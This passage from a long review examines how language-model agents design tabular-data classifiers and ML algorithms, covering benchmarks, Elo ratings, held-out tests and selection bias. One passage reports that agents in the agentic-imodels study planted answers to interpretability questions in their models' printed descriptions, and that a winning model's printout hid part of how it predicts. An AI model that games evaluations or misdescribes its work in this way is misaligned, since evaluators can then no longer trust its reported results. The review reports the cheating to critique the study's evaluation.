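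Claude's programs for two different prompts and Grok's program for a third all score exactly 0.9202, and two more of Claude's programs both score 0.8456. One matching pair among 40 scores in this range would be unremarkable, but three identical scores are unlikely to be a coincidence. The three programs may make the same predictions because each is an ordinary forest with additions that have no effect. A copying error in the table is also possible. The paper does not print the programs, so readers cannot check either explanation.

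### Rewriting the prompt or the code

Nixon and Singh also compared OMEGA's two ways of improving a classifier that already runs: using a new prompt and rewriting the code directly. The table gives the average scores.

| Language model | First version | After new prompt | After new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.885 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| GPT | 0.734 | 0.780 | 0.769 |
| Claude | 0.770 | 0.859 | 0.818 |
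| Grok | 0.778 | 0.763 | 0.798 |

New prompts raised scores more than new code did for three of the four models, but they lowered Grok's score. The paper's "% Improvement" column lists differences between min-max scores, multiplied by 100. Claude's rise from 0.770 to 0.859, for example, appears as 8.88%, although the relative increase is 11.6%. Neither figure measures how many more rows the new programs labelled correctly.

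It is hard to tell how much rewriting the prompt contributed. A new prompt leads to a new program, which might score higher just because the first was badly coded or scored low by chance. Running the original prompt a second time and comparing the result with the rewritten version would control for this. Nixon and Singh do not report such a control, or the number of programs behind each average.

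The low averages may be more informative than the gains. If the table uses the same scale as the main ranking, logistic regression would score 0.8708, higher than every average in the table except Gemini's. A few failed programs with scores near 0 could account for much of this. Still, the classifiers at the top of the ranking are clearly not typical of what the system produces.

### Missing controls

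The paper gives one score per classifier, with no repeated runs and no measure of uncertainty. For a rough estimate of how much chance could affect the scores, suppose each test set has 200 rows and the best and worst methods are 35 points apart. Suppose also that two equally good classifiers disagree on ten rows, and chance decides which one is right on each. The difference in their accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on each dataset, which is 0.045 on the min-max scale, or 0.010 after averaging over 20 datasets.

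Under these assumptions, two equally good classifiers would score at least 0.0065 apart about half the time, and at least 0.0189 apart, which is MetaSynthesisClassifier's lead, about 6% of the time. The smaller the test sets, the higher both figures would be. Stacking often works, which is a separate good reason to expect that MetaSynthesisClassifier has a real advantage.

Nixon and Singh say that DirectionalForest beats the scikit-learn baselines on a majority of the 20 datasets. They present the individual results as charts and do not test whether the majority could be due to chance. A classifier has to win on at least 15 of the 20 datasets for a simple sign test to reach the usual 5% threshold. They cite Janez Demšar's 2006 article on statistical comparisons of classifiers as a guide to good practice, but run none of the tests it recommends.

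The baselines are another weak point. The paper doesn't say whether they were tuned or whether the columns were on a common scale, which can greatly affect logistic regression and neural networks. HistGradientBoosting may rank below the random forest partly because its default settings require at least 20 training rows in each leaf of a tree, which can be too many for a small table. The baselines also leave out the strongest competitors, such as AutoGluon, which automatically combines many models, and neural networks pretrained on many tables.

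Nixon and Singh also held out no datasets. They used the same 20 to rank the classifiers and to report the winners' scores, so selection bias (the overestimate that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores) has probably inflated the scores at the top of the table. The size of the overestimate depends on how many classifiers the system tried. The ranking had at least 59 entries, but Nixon and Singh do not report how many programs they generated or discarded in total.

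In an interview on the podcast Net Society, Nixon argues that language models already produce plenty of ideas, and that the bottleneck is judging how good those ideas are and turning them into usable technology. OMEGA has made it much easier to turn ideas into usable technology, but it judges them by a single average, which can't distinguish an idea that works from one that merely does no harm.

Other researchers would have a hard time filling these gaps. The abstract directs readers to a Python package called omega-models, and the paper proposes infinity-bench as a public repository for testing new classifiers. As of early December 2026, neither seems to be available, and there is no sign of an independent replication or a later response from Nixon and Singh. The paper appeared at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The ICLR Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement's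 *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists it as one of 75 posters among 110 accepted papers.

Nixon's earlier library, omega-machine-learning, is still online and comes with a table of accuracies for three nearest-neighbour classifiers on six datasets, including Wine, Digits and Covertype. All 18 values are rounded multiples of 1/36 (for example, 0.972 is 35/36 and 0.611 is 22/36). A test set of 36 rows would be normal for Wine, which has 178 rows, but Covertype has more than half a million. The most likely explanation, though only an inference from the numbers, is that every column came from the same small test set or from test sets of the same size. If it was the same set each time, the table does not show performance on six datasets.

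## Stronger baselines for tabular data

A random forest with default settings, the baseline that OMEGA's best classifiers beat, ranks near the bottom of the methods that researchers now compare on tabular data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. It ran most models in three ways: with default settings, with the best of about 200 random combinations of settings, and as a weighted average of models with different settings (an ensemble). It then calculated Elo ratings from pairwise wins and losses, fixing the default random forest at 1000.

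| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |

LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are popular libraries for gradient boosting, and RealMLP is a neural network. Tuning alone adds 150 points to the random forest's rating, so a new classifier rated 1100 would usually beat the default forest but usually lose to the tuned one. The choice of library matters even more, since untuned CatBoost rates well above a forest that has been both tuned and ensembled.

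Tuning can also reverse the ranking of two methods. With default settings, CatBoost leads RealMLP by 186 points, but RealMLP leads by 80 when both are fully tuned. A researcher who tunes a new method but not the baseline can therefore mistake the effect of tuning for a better algorithm.

On TabArena, default LightGBM rates 206 points above the default forest, but in OMEGA's ranking, scikit-learn's similar HistGradientBoosting ranked below the forest. This may be because TabArena leaves out tables with fewer than 500 training rows and scores classifiers on their predicted probabilities instead of their accuracy. A claim of "better than scikit-learn" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method, settings, table sizes and metric.

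### How TabArena rates a method

Erickson and colleagues checked by hand 1,053 datasets that earlier benchmarks had used. They removed duplicates, tables made from images, artificial data, and tasks that nobody would need to solve in practice. They also set a minimum size, which would have excluded Iris. Only nine of the 72 datasets in a standard OpenML collection remained.

They ran three-fold cross-validation on each remaining dataset, repeating it ten times if the dataset had fewer than 2,500 rows and three times otherwise, which gave 30 or 9 test results per method. Tuning used only the training rows. The metric for two-class tasks was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For tasks with more classes it was log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and for regression it was root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures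 the typical size of an error.

An Elo rating predicts how often one method beats another. If the methods have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of wins for A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A method rated 1785 should win 66% of its comparisons with a method rated 1668. The gap is 117 points, so the expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−117/400)), or about 1/1.51. With a gap of 400 points, the higher-rated method should win ten comparisons for every one it loses.

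The formula counts wins but not their size, so a method that is always slightly better gets a very high rating. Like min-max scores, the ratings also depend on which methods are in the pool, so ratings from different years should not be compared directly. Tuned and ensembled LightGBM had 1532 points in 2025 and 1420 in a 2026 comparison, by which time many stronger models had joined the pool.

### The ladder in 2026

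*TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran its comparison on the same 51 datasets and again fixed the default forest at 1000.

| Method | Elo |
|---|---|
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1360 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1420 |
| Coding agent with a free choice of models, but no TabFM | 1469 |
| AutoGluon 1.3 | 1490 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | 1668 |
| TabFM, a tabular foundation model | 1785 |
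| TabFM+, the same model with generic additions | 1856 |
| Best agent-built pipeline around TabFM | 2013 |

The coding agent in the fourth row comes closest here to a language model building a good predictor from ordinary parts. It ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash inside Antigravity, a program that lets the model write and run code, and had six hours per dataset. Its programs were conventional. Of the 51 final pipelines, 45 used boosted trees, mostly LightGBM or CatBoost, and only six used a neural network. Slightly more than half blended two or more kinds of model.

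By the Elo formula, the agent should beat tuned LightGBM 57% of the time and lose to AutoGluon 1.3 slightly more often than it wins. Both differences are uncertain, since the 95% interval for AutoGluon 1.3 runs from about 80 points below its rating to 67 above. The agent is more clearly behind AutoGluon 1.5, to which it should lose about three comparisons in four.

AutoGluon is a free library that combines models more thoroughly than OMEGA's top entry, MetaSynthesisClassifier, which combines three. It trains boosted trees and neural networks with cross-validation, feeds their predictions to further layers of models, and combines the results. A user only has to supply a table, name the column to predict and set a time limit, which was four hours in these tests. Erickson and colleagues included it to represent the performance a practitioner can easily get. A generated classifier that loses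 to AutoGluon may still be interesting, but few people with a table of data would have a reason to use it.

### Models that learn from a table without training

Until recently, the best single models for tables were boosted trees. They had dominated for 20 years, according to *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), the *Nature* paper on a neural network called TabPFN. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a newer type of network that developers train once on a huge number of tables. It then makes predictions for a new table without further training.

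In the iris example from the start, a user would give the network the six flowers labeled with their species, plus a seventh without a label. The network processes all seven together and returns a probability of each species for the seventh flower, without growing trees or changing its weights. Language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

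*Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) describes how Google's version works. The network first alternates between the table's columns and rows, so that its representation of each value reflects the rest of that value's row and column. It then compresses each row into a single list of numbers. A final network makes the predictions by comparing the compressed rows, which takes far less computing than comparing every cell.

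TabFM was trained entirely on artificial data, because good real tables are scarce and companies keep most of theirs private. A program generated hundreds of millions of tables, linking the columns of each through random cause-and-effect relationships. The network learned to recognise many kinds of relationship from these tables, but it never learned what column names mean, so it treats a column called "blood pressure" like any other list of numbers.

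People designed all of this, including the layers, the generator of artificial tables and the training procedure. Kong and Das's team also built an extended version, TabFM-Ensemble, which Fu and colleagues call TabFM+. It multiplies pairs of columns to make new ones, adds columns that summarise the main patterns in the table, and averages 32 sets of predictions. These steps are the same for every dataset and raise TabFM's rating by 71 points.

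### An agent that edits the data and leaves the model alone

In TabFM-Auto, an agent tries to supply what TabFM lacks, which is knowledge of what the columns mean. The network stays frozen, and the agent may only edit four Python functions around it, plus TabFM's settings:

1. `preprocess` cleans the table, for example by marking a 0 as missing where 0 is an impossible measurement.
2. `engineer` adds new columns.
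3. `sample` chooses which training rows TabFM gets to see, which matters for very large tables and rare classes.
4. `postprocess` adjusts the predictions, for example by bringing the average probabilities closer to the real class frequencies.

At the start of a search, all four functions return their inputs unchanged, so the first score is that of plain TabFM. The agent reads the column names and task description, edits the functions and asks for a score. The score is the average from three-fold cross-validation on the training rows, and the agent keeps edits that improve it. The search ends after 96 evaluations or six hours on one H100 data-centre GPU. The candidate programs run without internet access and cannot open the test data.

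Freezing the network makes each evaluation quick because nothing needs training. It also removes a source of noise, since a retrained model can score better or worse by chance and hide the effect of a useful new column. When Fu and colleagues gave the same agent the same six hours without TabFM, it had to choose models, settings and columns at once, and ended 511 points lower.

A pipeline for one of the 51 datasets shows what the agents contributed. The data come from NASA tests of the noise that air makes as it flows past a wing section. The columns include the frequency of the sound, the speed of the air, and the thickness of the slow layer of air near the surface. The agent recognised the problem and added several quantities from acoustics. The most important idea fits in one line, simplified here:

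```
table["log_strouhal"] = np.log(frequency * thickness / speed)
```

Engineers call this ratio the Strouhal number. If the frequency and the air speed both double, the ratio stays the same, and so does much of the physics. Without the new column, TabFM would have to learn this relationship from examples, but the column provides it directly. The typical error of the noise predictions fell 17%, from 1.073 to 0.888.

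Another dataset concerns which Amazon employees should have access to which resources, and its columns hold only ID numbers. The agent counted how often each ID and each pair of IDs appeared, and the error fell by a quarter. It counted over the training and test rows together, whereas ordinary boosted trees learn from the training rows only. The rules allowed the agent to use the test rows without their labels, but a bank or hospital that has to classify cases one at a time as they arrive could not do the same.

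Formulas like the Strouhal number worked best. For the two configurations that Fu and colleagues examined closely, the average error fell by 7% to 8% on the 17 datasets with informative column names, and by 2% to 3% on datasets where the agent had to rely on statistical techniques. A few large gains raised these averages, and the median improvement was about 3% in the first group and 1% in the second.

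The pipelines also helped other foundation models. Fu and colleagues took the final functions from three configurations and ran them unchanged with three other networks, whose ratings rose by 69 to 143 points. TabICLv2 gained the most and EXAONE-Tabular, which was already strong, gained the least. So the agents had found facts about the data that several models could use. But each pipeline is specific to one dataset. The wing formula, for example, doesn't help predict which customers will leave a bank. An agent in TabFM-Auto works like a data scientist on one problem at a time, whereas OMEGA looks for a classifier that works on any table.

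Five combinations of agent software and language model took the top five places, with Elo ratings from 1940 to 2013. Running all five on 51 datasets cost about $17,600 in language-model fees, or around $70 per search. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex software with Claude Opus 5, lowered TabFM's average error by about 4%. Even that reduction was enough to win on most datasets, for a gain of 228 Elo points.

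### Searching on one split and testing on all of them

A full TabArena evaluation splits each dataset into training and test rows 9 or 30 times. Running a separate search for each split would have multiplied the cost by 16, so Fu and colleagues searched on the training rows of the first split and used the resulting pipeline for every split.

In the six-iris example, suppose the agent searches with flowers A to D in the first split, while E and F are held out for testing. The second split tests on A and B. The scorer retrains everything without them, so no labels leak directly, but the agent chose its functions partly because they predicted A and B well. Across all the splits, two thirds of the test predictions are for rows the agent had already used in its search, and only the first split is a clean test.

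Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and report ratings for the first split alone. The gains over plain TabFM look quite different there.

| Pipeline | Gain, all splits | Gain, clean split |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Opus 5 | +228 | +161 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | +208 | +53 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.8 Flash | +194 | +2 |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3.8 Flash | +173 | +73 |
| Codex, Gemini 3.8 Flash | +155 | −5 |
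| TabFM+ (no agent) | +71 | +63 |

The agents' average gain falls from 192 points to 57, slightly less than the gain of TabFM+. The gain of TabFM+ hardly changes, as expected of a method that nobody had fitted to these rows. Selection bias would produce this pattern.

A single split is a noisy test, however. The 95% intervals extend roughly 150 to 240 points either side of each agent's rating, and noise also tends to shrink the gaps between methods that are nearly equal. Fu and colleagues point out that the best configuration reduced the error almost as much on the clean split as on the others, by 3.7% against 4.5% for classification and by 3.2% against 3.3% for regression. But that configuration was the best of five, so it is the most likely to have benefited from luck.

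The results are more convincing for regression than for classification. On the clean split, all five configurations beat plain TabFM on the 13 regression datasets, and four of them beat TabFM+. On the 38 classification datasets, only two beat TabFM+, and two did worse than plain TabFM. Agents probably improve on a frozen TabFM where physical formulas apply. For classification, it is unclear whether their work adds anything to the generic steps in TabFM+. The gains from moving pipelines to other networks were also measured across all the splits, so they may be too high.

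### The same features on weak and strong models

How much an agent's new columns help depends on the model that uses them. *TabDAG* (Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve new columns for ten datasets and tested them with CatBoost, a neural network called TabM, and TabPFN. The typical improvement was about three times as large with CatBoost as with TabPFN.

One of their datasets was the same wing-noise table. CatBoost explained 94.6% of the variance with the original columns and 97.4% with the new ones. TabPFN explained 98.6% with or without them. Testing only CatBoost would have suggested a large success, although TabPFN was already more accurate without the new columns. The best set of columns in the study, from an older language-model method, lowered TabPFN's typical error on this table by about 5%. Fu and colleagues reported a 17% reduction with TabFM,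 but they used a different network, agent and splits.

Volkova and colleagues also included OpenFE, a baseline that Fu and colleagues left out. This 2023 program combines columns mechanically, without a language model, and keeps the combinations that help. OpenFE clearly improved on the original columns in 18 of 30 pairings of a dataset with a model, while TabDAG did so in 19. TabDAG had a better average rank, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Using both sets of columns together worked better than using OpenFE's alone, which suggests that the language model found useful columns that mechanical search misses.

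Much of TabDAG's gain did not require its full search. The team asked the language model for a set of columns 16 times, without feedback, and kept the best set. On validation data, this achieved a median of 79% of the full search's improvement with CatBoost. A single request with no selection made predictions worse on half of the datasets.

### Regressors that a language model can read

Agentic-imodels comes closer to OMEGA's aim of a general method, since Singh and colleagues wanted regressors that work on any table through scikit-learn's usual interface. The agents also had to make each model print a description from which another language model could work out its behaviour. In a typical test, GPT-4o reads the description and has to say what the model would predict for a given input. The interpretability score is the share of tests that GPT-4o passes.

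The agents, Claude Code and Codex, produced 467 working regressors in nine runs. The agents saw results on 65 discovery datasets, some of them repeats (one table about computer activity appears three times). Singh and colleagues cut every table to at most 1,000 rows and compared the regressors with 16 baselines, including linear regression, random forests, boosted trees and TabPFN. The baselines used their packages' default settings, though some chose a few values by cross-validation.

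To measure accuracy, Singh and colleagues ranked all 483 models on each dataset, averaged the ranks and divided by 483, so lower scores are better. TabPFN scored 0.16, an average rank of about 77th, and the best-known evolved model, HingeEBM, scored 0.19, or about 92nd. HingeEBM was far more interpretable, scoring 0.71 to TabPFN's 0.17. Plain linear regression scored 0.69 on interpretability but predicted much less accurately.

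HingeEBM predicts in two stages. The first is a piecewise-linear regression. For each feature $x$, it creates terms such as $\max(0, x - t)$, which is zero up to a threshold $t$ and then rises in a straight line. A standard method called the lasso drops the terms that aren't useful. If enough of the variation remains unexplained, the second stage fits an explainable boosting machine to the first stage's errors. This is an existing method that adds up one curve per feature. The final prediction is the sum of the two stages' outputs.

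The printed description shows only the first stage, which HingeEBM simplifies to a linear equation. Singh and colleagues show an example with artificial data in which the outcome rises by 1.5 for each unit of a feature $x_2$ above zero, but by only 0.3 per unit below zero. HingeEBM prints a single slope of 1.54. At $x_2 = -2$, with the other features at zero, the printed equation gives −3.2, while the true value is −0.6. The hidden stage is meant to correct such errors in the predictions, but the printout doesn't mention it. The printout also calls the model ridge regression, which is a different method. So part of HingeEBM's advantage comes from printing a simple equation while predicting with a more complicated model.

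Some of the agents cheated more openly by writing answers to the interpretability questions into the printed descriptions. Their models did much worse on 157 new questions. HingeEBM's 0.71 comes from the new questions, so it did not depend on these planted answers.

Singh and colleagues also tested 103 regressors from one run on 16 held-out datasets. The models' ranks on the old and new datasets had a correlation of 0.78, and the evolved models still had the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability. The most accurate evolved model was now a version of SmartAdditive, which adds up many single-split trees, smooths the resulting curve for each feature, and prints the curve as a single slope if a straight line fits it well. It scored 0.69 on interpretability, against 0.49 for the explainable boosting machine, and Singh and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive.

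### How far up the ladder agents have climbed

A coding agent limited to ordinary models beat tuned XGBoost and probably tuned LightGBM, but not AutoGluon, which anyone can run with a few lines of code. The evolved regressors came close to TabPFN on small tables when accuracy was only half of their task. OMEGA's classifiers have no TabArena rating. Their small lead over a random forest suggests they would be in the lower part of the TabArena ranking, although stacked models like the top entry might rank higher.

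The agents that rated higher had TabFM to build on. TabFM rates 317 points above the unaided agent before any edits to the pipeline, and on the clean split only the best of the five configurations was well ahead of TabFM+. The agents themselves contributed knowledge about particular datasets, such as the right formula for the noise of a wing. Some of this knowledge may come from contamination, since these datasets are public and people have written about them for years. No agent in these experiments designed or trained a tabular foundation model, the kind of invention that has raised the top ratings most since 2025.

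## Selection among noisy scores and tests on unseen datasets

On the one split that its agents had never searched, TabFM-Auto kept less than a third of its average gain over the plain model. Selection bias can cause a drop like this even without a bad idea or a mistake in the code. It arises whenever a system gives many candidates a noisy score, picks the highest and reports that same score as the winner's accuracy. The winner's score is usually high partly because the candidate is good and partly because of luck, and the luck does not carry over to new data. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate the size of this bias.

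### The best of sixty equal programs

Suppose a system writes $N$ programs that all have the same true accuracy $\mu$. The scorer returns

$$X_i = \mu + sZ_i,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The best observed score is $\mu + s\max_i Z_i$, so the overestimate is $s$ times the largest of $N$ random draws. If $\Phi(t)$ is the share of the bell curve below $t$, the chance that all the draws fall below $t$ is $\Phi(t)^N$. For $N = 60$ this chance reaches one half at $t = 2.27$. The average of the largest draw is slightly higher:

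$$E[\max_i Z_i] = \int t\,N\,\varphi(t)\,\Phi(t)^{N-1}\,dt \approx 2.32,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the curve. The best of sixty equal programs therefore beats its own true accuracy by about $2.3s$ on average.

To estimate $s$, suppose there are 20 datasets with 200 test rows each, and every program has a true accuracy of 90%. On one dataset, a program gets 180 rows right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.2 rows, which is 2.1 percentage points. Averaging over 20 datasets divides this by √20, so $s$ = 0.47 points. The best of the sixty programs should score about 91.1%, even though its true accuracy is also 90%.

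This calculation treats the programs' errors as unrelated, which exaggerates the bias. A scorer normally tests every candidate on the same rows, and an iris like flower F, the virginica with small petals, fools almost all of them. A test set with several such flowers lowers everyone's score together and has no effect on who wins. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two programs' scores, only the noise that they don't share matters for the selection, and the bias shrinks to

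$$s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;E[\max_i Z_i].$$

Two programs that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors would differ in correctness on 18% of the rows, or 36 out of 200. Two forests are much more alike. If they differ on only ten rows, $1-\rho$ is 10/36 and the unshared noise is 0.25 points.

| Programs tried | Bias, unrelated errors | Bias, ten differing rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 points | 0.38 points |
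| 60 | 1.10 points | 0.58 points |
| 1,000 | 1.54 points | 0.81 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of programs, so a search over a thousand candidates can still work. But a bias of 0.58 points is large compared with the small improvements claimed. With the 35-point range assumed earlier for OMEGA's 20 datasets, this bias equals 0.017 on the min-max scale, which is nearly the top entry's whole lead.

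In practice, candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true accuracies also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $\tau$, and the unshared noise has standard deviation $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+e^2)$ in expectation. If $\tau$ and $e$ are both 0.25 points, half of the lead is real on average. Picking the candidate with the top score is still the right choice, but that score is too high as an estimate of the candidate's true accuracy.

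### Searching on some datasets and testing on others

Larger test sets would reduce $s$, but a program could still be truly better on the twenty datasets in the search and no better anywhere else, perhaps because most of the twenty are small medical tables. To fix both problems, researchers can search on one group of datasets, the discovery datasets, then freeze the winning program and score it once on held-out datasets. Those scores played no part in the choice, so luck is as likely to lower them as to raise them. If a team instead tries ten finalists on the held-out datasets and reports the best, selection inflates the score again, as in the first row of the table.

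Scores also vary from run to run, because a random forest draws random samples and a language model writes a different program each time. Averaging over $R$ runs divides this part of the noise by √$R$. Rerunning the winning program is enough to evaluate that program, but evaluating the system that wrote it requires repeating the whole search.

A paired comparison tests the new program and the baseline on the same rows and requires nothing extra. In the example above, the difference between two programs' scores has a standard deviation of 0.67 points if they are tested on separate rows and 0.35 points if they are tested on the same rows. Matching that precision without pairing would take 3.6 times as many rows.

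On *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of 80 scientific-discovery problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. They both solved 36 problems and both failed on 30, so those 66 problems don't help distinguish them. Of the other 14, GPT-6 Astra solved 12 and Claude solved 2. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.3% of the time. In repeated runs on a subset of 20 problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 11, 13 and 13, and Claude solved 9, 8 and 12. A single run of each model on that subset could therefore have put Claude ahead, 12 to 11.

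### DiscoGen's hidden datasets

The task generator DiscoGen separates discovery datasets from held-out datasets in every task. A short configuration file specifies the field of machine learning, the modules that the agent may write, the two groups of datasets and a few other options. In one example, the field is reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The agent must write the loss function and the network architecture, starting from empty files. It can experiment on Ant, a simulated walking robot, and Freeway, a video game. The final test uses two other environments, Pusher and Craftax, which the agent is never told about.

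DiscoGen has 14 such fields, from image classification to greenhouse-gas prediction. For a field with $m$ modules, $d$ datasets and $b$ variants of the code, the number of possible tasks is

$$6b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1).$$

The factor of 6 is three goals (accuracy, energy or speed) times two starting points (empty files or working code). At least one module must be editable, which excludes one of the $2^m$ combinations. Each dataset can be used for discovery, for the final test or not at all, and the last bracket excludes the cases with no discovery dataset or no test dataset. Image classification has four modules and nine datasets, so it has 1,679,400 tasks. The total across fields is about 99 billion, but 98% of these tasks are in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and many differ only in their choice of datasets.

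Goldie and colleagues selected a small fixed set of these tasks as a benchmark, DiscoBench. Each field has one task per module, in which the agent writes only that module, and one task in which it writes all of them. They tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B). Each model attempted each task three times, with up to 24 hours and 80 to 100 actions per attempt, where an action might be editing a file or running an experiment. The baseline was the standard human-written code for the same modules, which is well known, so an agent could always have matched it by writing the same code.

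| | Valid solutions | Elo, discovery datasets | Elo, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |

On held-out datasets, the best agent is 146 points behind the baseline, so it should win about 30% of comparisons between the two. Between a third and a half of all attempts produced no valid result, mostly because of syntax errors or code that fitted only the discovery datasets.

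Writing every module at once was much harder than writing one. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 71% to 41%, and GPT-OSS's from 60% to 18%. *DiscoGen*, the project's web page by Goldie, Wang and colleagues, gives success rates by number of modules for one reinforcement-learning field. DeepSeek succeeded in 75% of attempts with one module, 47% with two, 8% with three and none with four. If each module independently had a 75% chance of working, the rate would still be 42% with three and 32% with four. But the modules also have to work together, and the agent has to finish them all within a limited number of actions.

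### How much of the agents' performance carried over

The baseline's rating rises by only 15 points from the discovery to the held-out datasets, with overlapping uncertainty intervals, and GPT-OSS gains more. For a cleaner comparison, Goldie and colleagues reran most of the single-module tasks until every model had three valid solutions. DeepSeek was then only 31 points behind the baseline on the discovery datasets, which is close to an even match. On the held-out datasets it was 155 points behind, which means it should win about 29% of comparisons with the baseline.

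Selection bias would produce this pattern, since the agents chose their final programs by their scores on the discovery datasets and nobody chose the baseline that way. But the two groups of datasets also differ, because Goldie and colleagues reserved the slow-running ones for the final test, and standard methods may have an advantage on larger problems. When agents wrote all the modules, the baseline's rating fell from 1443 on the discovery datasets to 1388 on the held-out ones, though the intervals are very wide because there were so few valid solutions.

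Goldie and colleagues also found that the models' rankings changed drastically between the two groups of datasets. Each task has only four competitors, so some change is expected from noise alone. They describe two algorithms that transferred especially well, neither of which had the top score during discovery. But they picked these two by their held-out results, so those results are subject to selection bias too.

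DeepSeek succeeded more often when it started from working code (92%) than when it started from empty files (75%). The programs that began as working code also performed better, winning about three quarters of the comparisons between the two groups, with an Elo rating of 1101 against 899. Many of them stayed close to the human-written original, so these results are weak evidence about the agent's ability to invent an algorithm.

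People who build agents can overfit in the same way as the agents. Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite DeepSeek's instructions 30 times in response to DeepSeek's results. When all 30 rounds used the same task, most of the final instructions concerned scores in the video game Breakout. With a new task in each round, the instructions were more general, and the agent's held-out rating was about 100 points higher in the fields used for tuning and 41 points higher in other fields. The ratings on discovery datasets did not improve steadily as the number of tasks grew, so a benchmark without held-out datasets would not have shown the trend.

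### Stronger models on another hidden test

All three models tested in DiscoBench date from 2025 and are well behind the current frontier. There appears to be no later DiscoBench run with stronger models, so its results are best read as measuring older, cheaper agents.

The closest substitute is a different benchmark, *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026). It gave agents, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, ten research codebases and four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in each. While working, an agent could check its ideas with an approximate test that used little compute. The organisers then took only the agent's source code, ran it from scratch for up to twelve hours, and measured the result with a hidden evaluator. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the algorithm that came with the codebase scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1.

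The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, where 0.1 matches the existing algorithm. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, a sixth of the way from the existing algorithm to a perfect score. Of the 124 attempts that scored below 0.1, 19 scored zero because they produced no usable model. Some of the others were near misses that chance could explain, since an unchanged algorithm run a second time would score below its first result about half the time. Success depended heavily on the task. Of 29 attempts, 27 beat the existing method for pruning a language model (removing weights to make it smaller), but only two beat the existing recipe for fine-tuning a model to write code.

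These agents beat or roughly matched the existing algorithm more often than the DiscoBench agents beat theirs, which fits with their being stronger. They also started from working code, and Chi and colleagues tested each new algorithm only on the problem it was written for, not on other datasets. On some tasks, the low-compute test drew on the same data as the final one. The hidden evaluator stops an agent from choosing its program by the final score, but the results don't show whether the new algorithms would help anywhere else.

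### Scaffolds that lost their lead

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found selection bias by scoring the winning candidates again. The candidates were agent scaffolds, programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer one question. A scaffold might prompt the model for a solution, then a critique, then a revision. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, and a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answered them.

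The scaffolds came from three search methods. ADAS and ShinkaEvolve build on earlier programs, and the third method is plain repeated sampling. Each scaffold attempted the 2024 questions three times, and each search kept the scaffold with the highest accuracy. On the 2025 questions, the selected scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. The accuracy of a simple majority vote, which asks the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer, fell by only about 5 points, and the vote outperformed all the selected scaffolds. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that should have affected the vote and the scaffolds alike.

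When Gideoni and colleagues ran the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three, the scaffolds were less accurate on the 2024 questions than they had been in the search. Repeated sampling had seemed to find the best scaffold, but that lead also disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of the scaffold from repeated sampling.

The formula for selection bias predicts a fall of about this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to 0.5 points would take more than 60 runs per question, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for three runs. For the best of 50 equally good scaffolds, the expected overestimate is 2.25 × 2.2, or about 5 points. Adding the 5 points that the majority vote lost gives 10. Real scaffolds are not equally good, so the match is partly luck, but noise of this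 size is enough to explain most of the fall.

Running every scaffold 60 times would be far too expensive. Gideoni and colleagues suggest an evaluation cascade, which gives every candidate a cheap first score and then runs only the top fifth many more times. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every candidate thoroughly. If ten of the 50 scaffolds advance to a second round of ten runs, and only the new scores count, the expected overestimate falls from 5 points to about 2.

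They also replaced average accuracy with the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every competing scaffold. This avoids choosing a scaffold that usually scores poorly but occasionally scores very high. With both changes, repeated sampling found a scaffold that still performed well on the 2025 questions and did about as well as a ten-way vote.

### Data that the language model already knows

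Held-out datasets are hidden from the search, but the language model's training data may already contain those datasets or known solutions to them, a problem called contamination. DiscoBench's final test includes CIFAR-100, an image collection that has been a standard benchmark for years, and a lot of public code is tuned to it. An agent with internet access can also look up a solution.

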